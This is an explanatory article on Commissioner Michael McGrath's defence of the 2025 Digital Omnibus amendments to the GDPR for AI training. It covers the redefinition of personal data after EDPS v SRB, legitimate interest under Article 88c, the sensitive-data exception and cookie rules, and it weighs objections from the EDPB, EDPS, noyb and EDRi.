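# Commissioner Michael McGrath's defence of the Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR for AI training

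## The GDPR, AI training and McGrath's position before November 2025

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost every organisation that handles information about people in the EU, including companies that train artificial intelligence models on text and images from the web. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several other data laws. Under one provision, AI developers could rely on "legitimate interest" rather than people's consent when they process personal data. Privacy groups objected at once. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, defended the amendments as targeted clarifications of what courts and regulators had already said. To assess that defence,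 readers need to know what the courts and regulators had said and what McGrath had promised earlier in the year.

McGrath, a former Irish finance minister, became commissioner for democracy, justice, the rule of law and consumer protection in December 2024. The Digital Omnibus came with a second proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), McGrath presented the GDPR amendments at the press conference. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, presented the delay to parts of the AI Act and a strategy for supplying European AI developers with data. The rule on AI training fell to McGrath because it would change the GDPR, not the AI Act.

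### The law as it stood

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not include a name. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or another person would be reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a company that can show its data is anonymous has no further duties under the law for that data.

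A developer that trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6. Consent requires each person to agree beforehand, which is hardly workable for a company that copies billions of web pages by and about people it has never dealt with. Legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f), lets the company proceed without asking if it needs the data for a legitimate aim and the interests of the people concerned do not override that aim. Those people have a right to object, but they must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it demonstrates compelling reasons of its own. Neither basis ranks above the other in law, but in practice relying on legitimate interest means that individuals have to object, rather than the company having to ask them first.

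Article 9 also bans the processing of special-category data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interest.

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, covers cookies. It requires a site to get consent before storing or reading information on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. The GDPR only tightened the meaning of consent, though people often blame it for the resulting banners.

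The Commission had seemed fairly content with all this. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), published that July, found "broad consensus" among stakeholders, data protection authorities and national governments that the GDPR had delivered important results, despite some challenges. The authorities had by then imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, two thirds of that sum in Ireland. Businesses complained that official guidelines were slow to arrive, too long and too theoretical, and asked for more of them on subjects including pseudonymisation and legitimate interest. The Commission emphasised clearer guidance, help for small organisations and more consistent enforcement. Sixteen months later, it proposed legislation on both pseudonymisation and legitimate interest.

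### What the regulators allowed: Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority, which supervises many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on AI. The EDPB brings together the national authorities, which had no common position on AI training. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), dated 17 December, gives them a framework for judging individual cases but does not approve any particular model or company.

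Industry cared most about whether a developer could rely on legitimate interest both to build a model and to run it. The answer was yes, if the developer passes a three-step test and documents its reasoning.

The test begins with the aim, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gave a conversational assistant and a fraud-detection system as possible examples, and few developers will fail this step. Necessity is harder to show, because the processing must serve the aim and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it. A developer that could achieve it with a model that involves no personal data therefore fails the necessity test. The amount of data also matters.

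The next step is to balance the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. The outcome depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect, and a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. With scraped data, the authorities may have to consider whether people even know that the information is online. The EDPB also pointed to *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on Meta's use of its users' data. The court accepted that "product improvement" might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override the interests of users, especially children, given the scale of the processing.

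A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards. It could replace names and email addresses in the training set with fake ones, wait between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to exercise their rights, or skip websites whose robots.txt files (instructions to automated crawlers) disallow scraping. It could also let people opt out without giving reasons, which goes further than the ordinary right to object. The EDPB offered these measures as suggestions, calling its list "non-exhaustive and non-prescriptive". A measure that the GDPR already requires does not count as an additional safeguard.

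Other parts of the opinion were less welcome to developers. The EDPB declined to treat trained models as anonymous by default, because personal data can remain in a model's parameters and sometimes be retrieved. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. If the training broke the law, an authority may order the developer to erase the dataset or, where proportionate, the model. But a developer that unlawfully trains a model and then anonymises it may still operate it, because the GDPR no longer applies to that operation.

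The EDPB expressly left special-category data out of its analysis. It did remind the authorities of another holding from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the Article 9 ban covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. This is so even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, the rule is a serious problem for anyone who scrapes the web, since some page in any large collection will mention somebody's illness or politics. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public helps only a little, because the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The opinion is therefore good authority that legitimate interest can cover AI training on ordinary personal data, but it is no authority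 for training on sensitive data.

Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations appreciated the explicit confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped to move from theory to practical solutions.

### The spring 2025 plan: record-keeping

McGrath's first announcements about the GDPR concerned a much smaller change than the later one on AI training. The EU was already under pressure to deregulate. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised the GDPR by name at a summit in Paris, where Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, agreed that the EU must "cut red tape". Some weeks later McGrath told a webinar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the GDPR would "feature in a future omnibus package" (an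 omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once). White reported in *European commissioner discusses EU-US Data Privacy Framework, potential GDPR reform* that McGrath had in mind record-keeping by organisations with fewer than 500 people, and that he promised to preserve the law's core objective.

The duty comes from Article 30, which requires organisations to keep a record of what data they process and how. Those with fewer than 250 employees already had a partial exemption. In April McGrath gave reporters in Dublin the same message, according to The Journal's *Proposals to cut GDPR red tape is ‘forthcoming’, says Commissioner McGrath*.

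On 6 May he wrote to the EDPB and to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. They replied two days later in a joint letter, *Commission draft proposal on the simplification of record-keeping obligation* (2025). They gave the plan "preliminary support" and asked for more detail, including how many companies it would affect, according to MLex's *EU data protection watchdogs support plans for targeted GDPR simplification* (2025). By the time the Commission published its proposal on 21 May, it had raised the threshold to 750 employees, but it kept the duty to keep records for high-risk processing.

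In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė (2025) recalled that the Commission had said repeatedly during 2024 that it would not reopen the GDPR. According to Pliauškaitė, McGrath had stressed that the simplification would be limited to record-keeping. Pliauškaitė thought it unclear whether the Commission would go on to other parts of the GDPR.

In these reported remarks, McGrath announced neither a rule on AI training nor a new definition of personal data. This doesn't prove he was inconsistent, since his plans may have changed and one of the two authorities he later cited did not yet exist, but the other, the EDPB's opinion, had been public since December.

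### What the Court decided: EDPS v SRB

The missing legal authority came on 4 September 2025, in a case unrelated to AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution, and in 2018 it invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether it owed them compensation. Through an online form, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments. The SRB sent 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. The comments were therefore pseudonymised data, which lack direct identifiers but can be linked back to people using separate information.

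Several of the commenters complained to the EDPS that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the EDPS agreed. The SRB replied that the coded comments were not personal data once they reached Deloitte, and in 2023 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the EDPS's decision. On appeal, the EDPB intervened in support of the EDPS. The Commission intervened in support of the SRB, according to the official notice of the judgment, the CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Commission had therefore argued in court for a narrower reading of personal data before it proposed to write one into law.

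In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU set aside the General Court's ruling but rejected the EDPS's broadest argument, that pseudonymised data remain personal for everybody as long as the identifying information exists somewhere. It held that such data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments the SRB had sent to Deloitte were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding and the coding in fact prevented it from identifying the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. The court did not need to decide whether Deloitte met those conditions, and did not do so, because the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises at collection and depends on whether the controller, rather than the recipient, can identify them.

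The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, and the courts interpret the two alike. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, called the result a Pyrrhic victory for the EDPS and the EDPB. They won the appeal, but the Court upheld the relative approach to personal data that they had opposed.

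However, if the holder of pseudonymised data passes them to someone who can reasonably identify the people concerned, the data are personal for both the transfer and anything the recipient does with them. Chiara observed that an organisation may therefore need safeguards against identification by others, even while the data are not personal in its own hands.

The judgment left much open. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, noted that the judges had considered only the intended recipient, not outsiders who might gain access, and had not supplied everything needed to assess the risk of re-identification. On this reading, it would be "risky and inappropriate" to argue from the judgment that pseudonymisation always makes data anonymous for another controller. The judges also did not settle the position of processors, firms that handle data on a controller's behalf. The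 EDPS had argued that Deloitte was one, but raised the point too late. Chiara sets out two possible answers. A processor might have to share the controller's perspective, in which case the data stay personal. Or it might in theory reuse data it cannot link to anyone, including to train algorithms, without triggering the GDPR, provided the controller had told people this could happen.

The difference could matter a great deal to AI developers when a hospital or a bank gives them records without names, but it matters much less for scraped web pages, which are full of names. The case went back to the General Court, which still had to rule on the SRB's complaint that the EDPS had infringed its right to good administration.

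### The leaked draft

A draft of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in early November 2025 went far beyond record-keeping. One controversial provision would have narrowed the definition of special-category data. In a summary quoted by the IAPP, Ruth Boardman, a partner at Bird & Bird, said data would have qualified only if they "directly revealed" a person's health, political opinions, religious beliefs or another listed characteristic. The Court of Justice had taken the opposite approach a year earlier in *Lindenapotheke*, a German case about online sales of medicines. It held that a customer's order can count as health data because it allows conclusions about the customer's health.

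Under the leaked test, information from which an illness or a sexual orientation can only be inferred would have lost the protection of Article 9 and become ordinary personal data, which a company may process on the basis of legitimate interest. For developers who scrape the web, that would have removed part of the difficulty that remained after the EDPB's opinion. The change would have reversed some existing case law, so it could not have been called a codification. Anu Talus, the chair of the EDPB, told the IAPP that changes to the special categories would be "concerning" and might go too far. The Commission dropped the provision before publishing the proposal on 19 November, though the rest of the text stayed fairly close to the leaked version.

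## The November 2025 proposal and McGrath's case for it

McGrath presented the published text in Brussels on 19 November 2025 with Virkkunen and Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy and simplification. According to the IAPP, he told reporters that it was "not a reopening of the GDPR". Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* quotes him more fully: "We are not reopening the GDPR, its core remains completely intact." He said the amendments reflected judgments of the Court of Justice, opinions of the EDPB and months of talks with stakeholders from within the EU. The last point mattered because some suspected that the pressure had come from Washington. Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, had written the day before that no one was fooled about the "transatlantic origin" of such attempts.

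McGrath's answers to the press were short. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation for officials from the member states dated 21 November, gives the reasons for the individual amendments. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the amendments, prints the current and proposed texts side by side in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026).

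### Who holds personal data: Articles 4(1) and 41a

The proposal would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add three sentences to it. Information about a person would not be personal data for everyone merely because somebody else can identify that person. It would not be personal "for a given entity" if that entity cannot identify the person by the means it is reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal for that entity merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

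Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI developer. The records remain personal data for the hospital, which still needs a legal basis for sending them. But if the developer cannot realistically identify the patients, the records are not personal data in its hands, and the GDPR does not cover the training. The developer then needs no legal basis, the patients have no right to object to the training, and the ban on processing health data does not apply.

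The European Commission told the member states that companies were unsure when a person counts as "indirectly identifiable", and that the amendment reflected the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. McGrath made the same argument in general terms in his remark about "significant judgements". An article published by the IAPP defends the wording in more detail. It argues that none of the added wording is novel, because it follows the court's case law, some of it long-standing, and a principle already in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles.

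This is fairly convincing for the first two sentences. The third needs more care, because the court also held that when a holder passes data to someone who can identify the people concerned, the data are personal for the transfer too. The proposed sentence refers to a "potential" recipient, so the two may be compatible. But a company that read only the new definition might conclude it could pass such data on freely.

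Article 41a would let the Commission adopt implementing acts to specify when pseudonymised data are no longer personal for certain entities. Implementing acts are detailed rules made under an existing law without a new vote in Parliament. The Commission would first have to assess the available techniques and develop criteria for judging the risk of re-identification. It would also have to involve the EDPB closely. The EDPB would have eight weeks to give an opinion on each draft, but a committee of national representatives would vote on the draft. A company that met the criteria could use this as evidence that nobody can trace its data back to individuals, but meeting them would not be sufficient proof by itself.

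The Commission justified Article 41a by saying that companies currently have to judge case by case whether data are anonymous for a particular recipient, which it called "very resource-intensive". That may well be a good reason, but it has little to do with case law. The judges in *EDPS v SRB* were interpreting a definition and did not have to consider who should write the technical criteria for applying it.

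### Legitimate interest for AI: Article 88c

Article 88c, the provision on AI training, would let a controller rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate" when it needs to process personal data for its own interests in developing or operating an AI system or model. The balancing test would remain, so the controller could not rely on this basis where the interests or rights of the people concerned override its own, in particular where they are children. EDRi wants the article, if it survives, to state explicitly that AI training is not presumed legitimate.

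The article also attaches safeguards. Developers would have to keep personal data to a minimum when they select sources and when they train and test a model. They would have to tell people more about what they do, and to protect any personal data that remain in the finished model. (The proposed text actually requires protection against "non-disclosure" of such data, which must be a drafting error for disclosure.)

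Finally, developers would have to give people an unconditional right to object. People would no longer need to give personal grounds, and a developer could not override an objection with compelling reasons of its own. The EDPB had listed an opt-out without reasons among the optional measures that might help a developer pass the balancing test, but the Commission would make it compulsory. On paper, this is stricter than existing law, and it is probably McGrath's best evidence for his position.

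Legitimate interest would not be available where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this exception unhelpful because member states could require consent for AI and so undermine harmonisation. A developer might then face different rules in different countries, although the Commission lists harmonisation among the aims of the amendments.

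McGrath was more specific about this provision than about the definition of personal data. He said organisations could rely on legitimate interest for AI "provided they fully comply with all existing GDPR safeguards". In RTÉ's *EU Commission proposes simplification of digital rules*, he described consent and legitimate interest as two gateways already in the GDPR. "That's not changing," he said. He then presented the EDPB's acceptance of legitimate interest for AI, subject to conditions, as "what is changing here", although the EDPB opinion was already eleven months old.

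The EDPB had already said that legitimate interest can cover AI training, but the Commission's slides refer to a "lack of clarity" about whether developers can rely on it. The best argument for legislating is that courts need not follow an EDPB opinion, which is only guidance, while an article of the GDPR binds courts and authorities in every member state. Developers would no longer have to fear a ruling that legitimate interest can never cover AI training, but they would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, which are harder.

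Some German commentary supports McGrath's description of the provision as a clarification. Sens and Sievers, in *Art. 88c DS-GVO-E* (2026), concluded that the article essentially confirms what already applies and gives companies no real solution to the main data protection questions about AI. But the Commission also expected the change to support the development of European AI, and if Sens and Sievers are right, a provision that changes so little cannot do much for developers.

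### Sensitive data left in AI systems: the Article 9 exception

Another amendment would add a point (k) to Article 9, creating an exception to the ban on processing sensitive (special-category) data for the development and operation of AI systems and models. Under a new paragraph 5, a developer would have to take appropriate measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing such data. If it still found sensitive data in its training, testing or validation datasets, or in the system or model, it would have to remove that data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the data in place, but would have to act without undue delay to stop the system from using it to produce outputs and to keep it from third parties.

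The exception addresses the problem that *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* creates for web scraping, where one sensitive item can bring a whole batch under the ban. No filter is perfect, and removing one item from a trained model may require retraining it. Under the exception, a developer that had made a serious effort to keep such data out could continue lawfully. The European Commission told the member states that the exception covers sensitive data only when their processing is "residual". Point (k) does not contain that word and is broadly drafted, so the limit depends on how strictly authorities enforce the duties to avoid and remove the data.

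Some press reports conflated this exception with Article 88c. Agence Europe, for example, reported that the Article 9 amendment would make AI development a "legitimate interest" in using sensitive data, and that it was based on the EDPB's opinion. But point (k) would only lift the ban on processing sensitive data. It would not supply the legal basis that Article 6 requires for all processing of personal data. A developer with medical details scattered through its training set would therefore have to meet the conditions for both point (k) and, most likely, legitimate interest.

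The EDPB's opinion did not cover sensitive data, so McGrath cannot use it to justify the Article 9 exception, which would be new law. The Digital Omnibus on AI has a separate rule that would let companies deliberately process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems.

### Cookies and browser signals: Articles 88a and 88b

The most visible change for the public would be to cookie banners. Article 88a would move the rules on access to people's devices from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR wherever personal data are involved. Consent would remain the general rule, with exceptions for transmitting a communication, providing a service the user has asked for, measuring a site's own audience in aggregate, and keeping a service or device secure. Users could refuse everything else with a single click, and a site could not ask them again for the same purpose for at least six months.

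McGrath said people would be able to accept or refuse with one click, and anyone returning to a site within six months of answering would not have to answer again. This slightly simplifies the proposal, under which six months is the minimum period for respecting a refusal, while someone who has accepted need not answer again while the consent remains valid. The European Commission justified the change partly by "fatigue", since people click banners away without making an informed choice, and partly by the cost of the banners, which it put at €400 a year per website.

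The six-month rule works site by site, so a person who visits a new site would still see a banner there. Article 88b is meant to deal with this by letting people set their preferences once, in a browser or another tool, and requiring sites to respect the machine-readable signal. Media service providers would be exempt, so news sites could keep asking for consent. The obligation would also start only after two years, as EDRi complained in a statement quoted by RTÉ.

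The two articles matter to McGrath's case because they offer ordinary users something they can notice. The IAPP quoted him as saying the reform was meant "to make sure users can express real choices". Neither article settles whether a company may train AI on data it has collected.

### The Politico interview

McGrath spoke to Politico about a week after the press conference. *EU Privacy Guardian Signals End to Overhaul of Landmark Data Law*, an account by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, reported his view that Europe was close to, or perhaps already at, the point where further major changes might undermine its high level of data protection. He had no plans to propose more GDPR amendments in the near term and expected the cookie changes to benefit both the public and business.

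This seems inconsistent with what he had said on 19 November, because amendments that only restate existing law should not bring the GDPR any closer to a limit. McGrath may have been thinking of the whole package, which includes amendments that clearly change the law, such as longer deadlines for reporting data breaches. In any case, the interview suggests that he saw the package as reducing protection somewhat, or at least as leaving less room for further change.

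His assurance also covered only his own plans for one law. On the day it published the proposal, the Commission opened a "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the cumulative effect of its digital legislation. It planned to adopt the review in early 2027. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament's internal market committee, noted that the findings could inform another omnibus.

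### McGrath's claims

Taken together, these statements amount to four separate claims. They need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

**The amendments codify case law.** The strongest form of this argument is that the court's reading of "personal data" already binds everyone, whether or not Parliament and the Council adopt the Omnibus. Writing it into the GDPR would spare small companies from studying judgments and help national authorities apply the same rule. Comparing the three new sentences of Article 4(1) with what the court held would test this claim. The claim can hardly extend to the whole package, since no judgment required Article 41a or the new exception in Article 9. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė write cautiously that the Commission's approach to identifiability "is presented as codifying case law".

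The claim that the changes follow the EDPB rests on Article 88c, which would keep the balancing test and turn one of the EDPB's suggestions into a duty. Testing the claim means comparing the conditions in the EDPB's earlier opinion with those in the article. The EDPB's own view of the proposed text carries more weight than the Commission's account of that opinion.

**The changes are limited in scope.** The European Commission told the member states that stakeholders regarded the GDPR as balanced and had made "no call for a general reopening", but that some wanted targeted amendments. It relied in particular on a stakeholder meeting about the GDPR on 16 July 2025. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, likewise describes "a limited set of amendments". The existing legal bases, the general ban on processing sensitive data and the national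 authorities would remain.

The proposal also includes amendments beyond those that dominated the debate. If people requested access to their personal data for purposes other than protecting it, companies could refuse or charge a fee. Companies would have to report only data breaches likely to result in a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Other amendments concern automated decisions and the information companies must give people about their data.

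At least two more proposed changes could affect AI. A new definition of "scientific research" would include technological development that also serves a commercial interest. An amendment to Article 5 would treat further use of data for research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, without the usual compatibility test. Article 5 sets out the GDPR's principles, so the Commission's statement that the amendments "do not affect the GDPR core principles and requirements" is not literally true, even if this amendment turns out to have little practical effect.

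Counting articles is a poor measure of scope. Three sentences in Article 4(1) could decide whether the GDPR applies to a dataset at all, which matters far more than a new deadline for reporting breaches. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė found the GDPR amendments to be the most far-reaching part of the package.

McGrath argued that the changes would keep protection as strong as before. According to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025), he said the aim was to "maintain the effectiveness and integrity of this landmark regulation" while answering calls to simplify it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an official summary of the proposal, describes the measures as technical and designed to preserve the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. McGrath still held this position in November 2026, when he said that simplification "does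 not mean deregulation" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026). He can point to the proposed unconditional right to object and one-click refusal, neither of which people clearly have now.

This is the most important of the four claims, and the hardest to establish because it does not follow from the others. Even if the changes codified *EDPS v SRB* faithfully, people could have less protection in practice if authorities had previously treated all pseudonymised data as personal. Testing the claim requires checking whether each amendment would remove a right people can use today, and whether the new safeguards would make up for the loss.

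## The objections of privacy groups and data protection authorities

Before the Commission published its proposal, noyb, EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the leaked draft in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens*. The Austrian association noyb is chaired by Max Schrems, whose complaints led the Court of Justice to strike down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. When the official text appeared, noyb accused the Commission of wanting to "wreck core GDPR principles". Amnesty International was another early critic.

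The EDPB's view mattered more to McGrath's defence than the predictable opposition of privacy campaigners, because he had cited the board's opinions in support of the amendments. On 11 February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS published a joint opinion on the package. They supported the aim of simplification and welcomed several of the changes, but "strongly urge[d]" Parliament and the Council not to adopt the new definition of personal data. In a statement noyb published the same day, Schrems said the authorities had recognised the key changes as "neither 'technical changes' nor 'simplification'". His summary is fair to what they wrote about the definition, but much less fair to the rest of the opinion.

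### Does the new definition codify the ruling?

PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* (2026) quotes at length from the 47-page joint opinion. The authorities wrote that the amendment to Article 4(1) "goes far beyond a targeted modification of the GDPR" and does more than codify case law. Their main legal objection was to the amendment's last sentence, on potential later recipients, because it omits the court's holding that if a supplier passes data to someone who can identify the people concerned, the data are personal for the supplier too.

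The authorities also worried that a company could evade the rules by putting the identifying information in one entity and the processing in another, then arguing that the second handles no personal data. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported the authorities' concern that the wording could encourage controllers to look for loopholes.

noyb's *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis* (2025) had examined very similar wording in the leaked draft. noyb accepted that judging identifiability separately for each controller had some basis in case law, although it thought the draft stretched that basis. It considered two other elements clearly contrary to the case law. One was the disregard of later recipients. The other was that the draft counted only the means that the company itself was likely to use.

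The second objection has some force. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a visitor's changing IP address could be personal data for a website operator that could not identify the visitor on its own, because the operator might lawfully obtain the name with help from the authorities and the internet provider. Recital 26 of the GDPR also refers to means likely to be used by the controller "or by another person". A court could read the proposed text the same way, since asking someone else for help is one of the means a company has. But the text does not say so, which is a weakness in an amendment meant to clarify the law.

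Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs defended the amendment in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). They pointed out that the court had expressly refused to treat pseudonymised data as personal for everyone, and listed earlier judgments, including *Breyer*, in which it had considered what a particular holder of data could do. They argued that this answers the charge of "selective codification", which is that the Commission took one element from one ruling. Kaufmann (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*, attributes that charge to the authorities, and EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* also makes it. The lawyers conceded that the amendment's last sentence might cause uncertainty and harm data protection, but they blamed the drafting and did not consider this a reason to abandon the amendment.

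The EDPB, the EDPS and the Commission all took part in the case, so neither side is a neutral reader of the judgment. Some critics also claim too much. EDRi states without qualification in its July 2026 position that pseudonymised data "remain personal data under the GDPR", which is hard to reconcile with the court's holding that this is not true for every holder. On later recipients, however, the court's wording supports the authorities.

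The disagreement is narrow, as an example shows. Suppose a supermarket chain replaces the names of its loyalty-card customers with random codes, keeps the key that links codes to names, and gives the purchase records to an AI developer. The developer trains a model on the records and later sells a copy of them to a data broker that can match the purchases with its existing customer profiles.

| | Under *EDPS v SRB* | Under the proposed Article 4(1) |
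|---|---|---|
| Supermarket, which holds the key | Owes GDPR duties. It needs a legal basis for sharing the records and must tell customers at collection who will receive them. | Owes the same duties. |
| Developer, while it trains the model | Owes none for the records if it has no realistic way to identify the customers, including by cross-checking with other data. | Owes none, on the same condition. |
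| Developer, when it sells the records to the broker | Owes GDPR duties for the sale, because the broker can identify the customers. | Disputed. The last sentence may free it from those duties. |
| Broker | Owes GDPR duties. | Owes the same duties. |

The ruling and the proposal treat the training itself the same way. An AI developer that receives properly coded records and keeps them to itself gains only a clearer text to rely on. The dispute is about selling the records to a broker. The authorities take the amendment's last sentence to mean that the broker's ability to identify people does not count against the developer. The Commission can reply that a "potential" recipient is a hypothetical one, and that the court's rule still covers a sale to an actual broker. If the Commission meant this, it could resolve the dispute by adding a sentence to the amendment that says so.

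The table also simplifies the supermarket's position. The Squire Patton Boggs lawyers accept that the supermarket needs a legal basis for sharing the records. But they argue that if the developer has only a theoretical chance of identifying anyone, this should count in favour of sharing, particularly when the supermarket relies on legitimate interest. On this view, good pseudonymisation helps the supermarket as well as the developer.

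The developer may never learn a customer's name but still be able to follow the code. It might then recognise a returning customer and show that person higher prices, which Recital 26 calls "singling out". The Squire Patton Boggs lawyers thought the authorities had identified a real problem and suggested that the definition should cover it. EDRi fears that large parts of online tracking, which relies on cookies and device identifiers, could otherwise escape the GDPR. To enforce their rights, people would also first have to show that the data were personal, without having access to them.

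By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that supports the amendment, complains that the GDPR has become a "law of everything". It says authorities and activists treat any code that can single out a user as personal data, even if the company has no realistic way to identify that person. This is a coherent argument for a narrower law, but it is hard to reconcile with McGrath's assurance that protection would stay the same.

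The EDPB and EDPS objected to Article 41a, which would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data cease to be personal for certain entities. They wrote that such rules could in practice redefine the scope of data protection law, and that independent authorities should apply legal definitions, under the control of the courts. According to datenschutz notizen's *Digital Omnibus Part 2*, the EDPB was already preparing new guidance on pseudonymisation and anonymisation and thought this a better way to address the questions left by *EDPS v SRB*. Businesses had asked for guidance on the subject in 2024, and it had been slow to arrive.

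The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, raised an economic objection. Its *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a definition of personal data that depends on who holds the data makes every company in a chain carry out its own assessment. Large companies can absorb the cost, but small ones may not be able to. The objection applies only partly to the Omnibus, because *EDPS v SRB* already requires such assessments. Still, it casts doubt on how much the amendment would simplify compliance. The law firm King & Spalding gave this part of the package a simplification score of "close to zero", except for its provision on biometrics.

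### What does Article 88c add?

The EDPB had already accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on ordinary personal data. Critics therefore had to explain what was wrong with adding this to the GDPR, and they gave quite different answers.

The data protection authorities considered Article 88c unnecessary because they had already confirmed in Opinion 28/2024 that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest. If Parliament and the Council kept the article, the authorities wanted it to mention the three-step test explicitly. They also said that the phrase "where appropriate" was unclear, that nobody had defined the "enhanced transparency" developers would owe, and that the unconditional right to object belonged with the general right to object in Article 21.

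Practice in the member states largely supports these objections. CERRE reports that the French authority, the CNIL, regards legitimate interest as generally the most suitable basis when a developer collects data without direct contact with the people concerned, as in web scraping. The Italian authority, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, accepted that OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest to train on users' conversations, but not on its contract with them. When it later acted against the chatbot Replika, it objected to the company's poor assessment of its legitimate interest but did not challenge the legal basis itself. Regulators and companies disagree over whether a particular developer has met the conditions, which Article 88c would not settle.

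Developers may still have reason to want a law. A court in Rome annulled the Italian authority's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026, which shows that courts do not always uphold an authority's view of the GDPR. ICLE considers the article necessary because EDPB guidance leaves companies without certainty.

EDRi accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper basis for AI training if the developer applies the test correctly. But it argues that a special article for AI sends a "strong interpretative signal", and that companies and authorities might start to presume that training is lawful. It also objects to singling out one technology in a law that otherwise applies to all technologies. noyb went further and called the proposal "a free pass to process user data for AI training", though it noted in the same statement that companies would still have to carry out the three-step test.

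The text gives little direct support to EDRi's fear of a presumption, since it keeps the balancing test and gives people a stronger right to object. But a presumption could still develop in practice, because an authority with few staff may well examine a developer less closely once the GDPR names AI training as a possible legitimate interest. If McGrath is right that the law is not changing, the Commission would lose nothing by adding the sentence EDRi asks for, stating that the article creates no presumption.

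EDRi is less persuasive when it predicts that developers will reject objections because honouring them would undermine the whole system. Under Article 88c, developers would have no legal ground to reject them. EDRi's more practical point is that people seldom know whether a training set includes their data, so they are unlikely to object.

In an opinion article for the IAPP, Lokke Moerel, a professor of global ICT law at Tilburg University, distinguishes between companies that train on their own users' data and those that scrape the web. In May 2025, when Meta began training on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, the Irish data protection authority accepted an opt-out after Meta agreed to changes that included a simpler objection form and a longer notice period. Two days later, a court in Cologne refused to stop the training, and the Hamburg authority dropped its urgent procedure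 for the sake of a consistent European approach. The Dutch authority expressed serious concerns about similar plans by LinkedIn but, by Moerel's account, did not follow them up. Moerel concludes that European authorities more or less agree, which makes the amendment seem unnecessary for training on a company's own users' data.

Moerel thinks an opt-out would do harm if applied to scraped data. A developer that has copied much of the web has no list of the people mentioned there and no way to contact them. Offering them all an opt-out would require a global database of objectors, which Moerel calls a practical impossibility. The opt-out would also protect only those who signed up. Moerel asks whether developers could then do as they liked with the data of an elderly grandmother who forgot to object.

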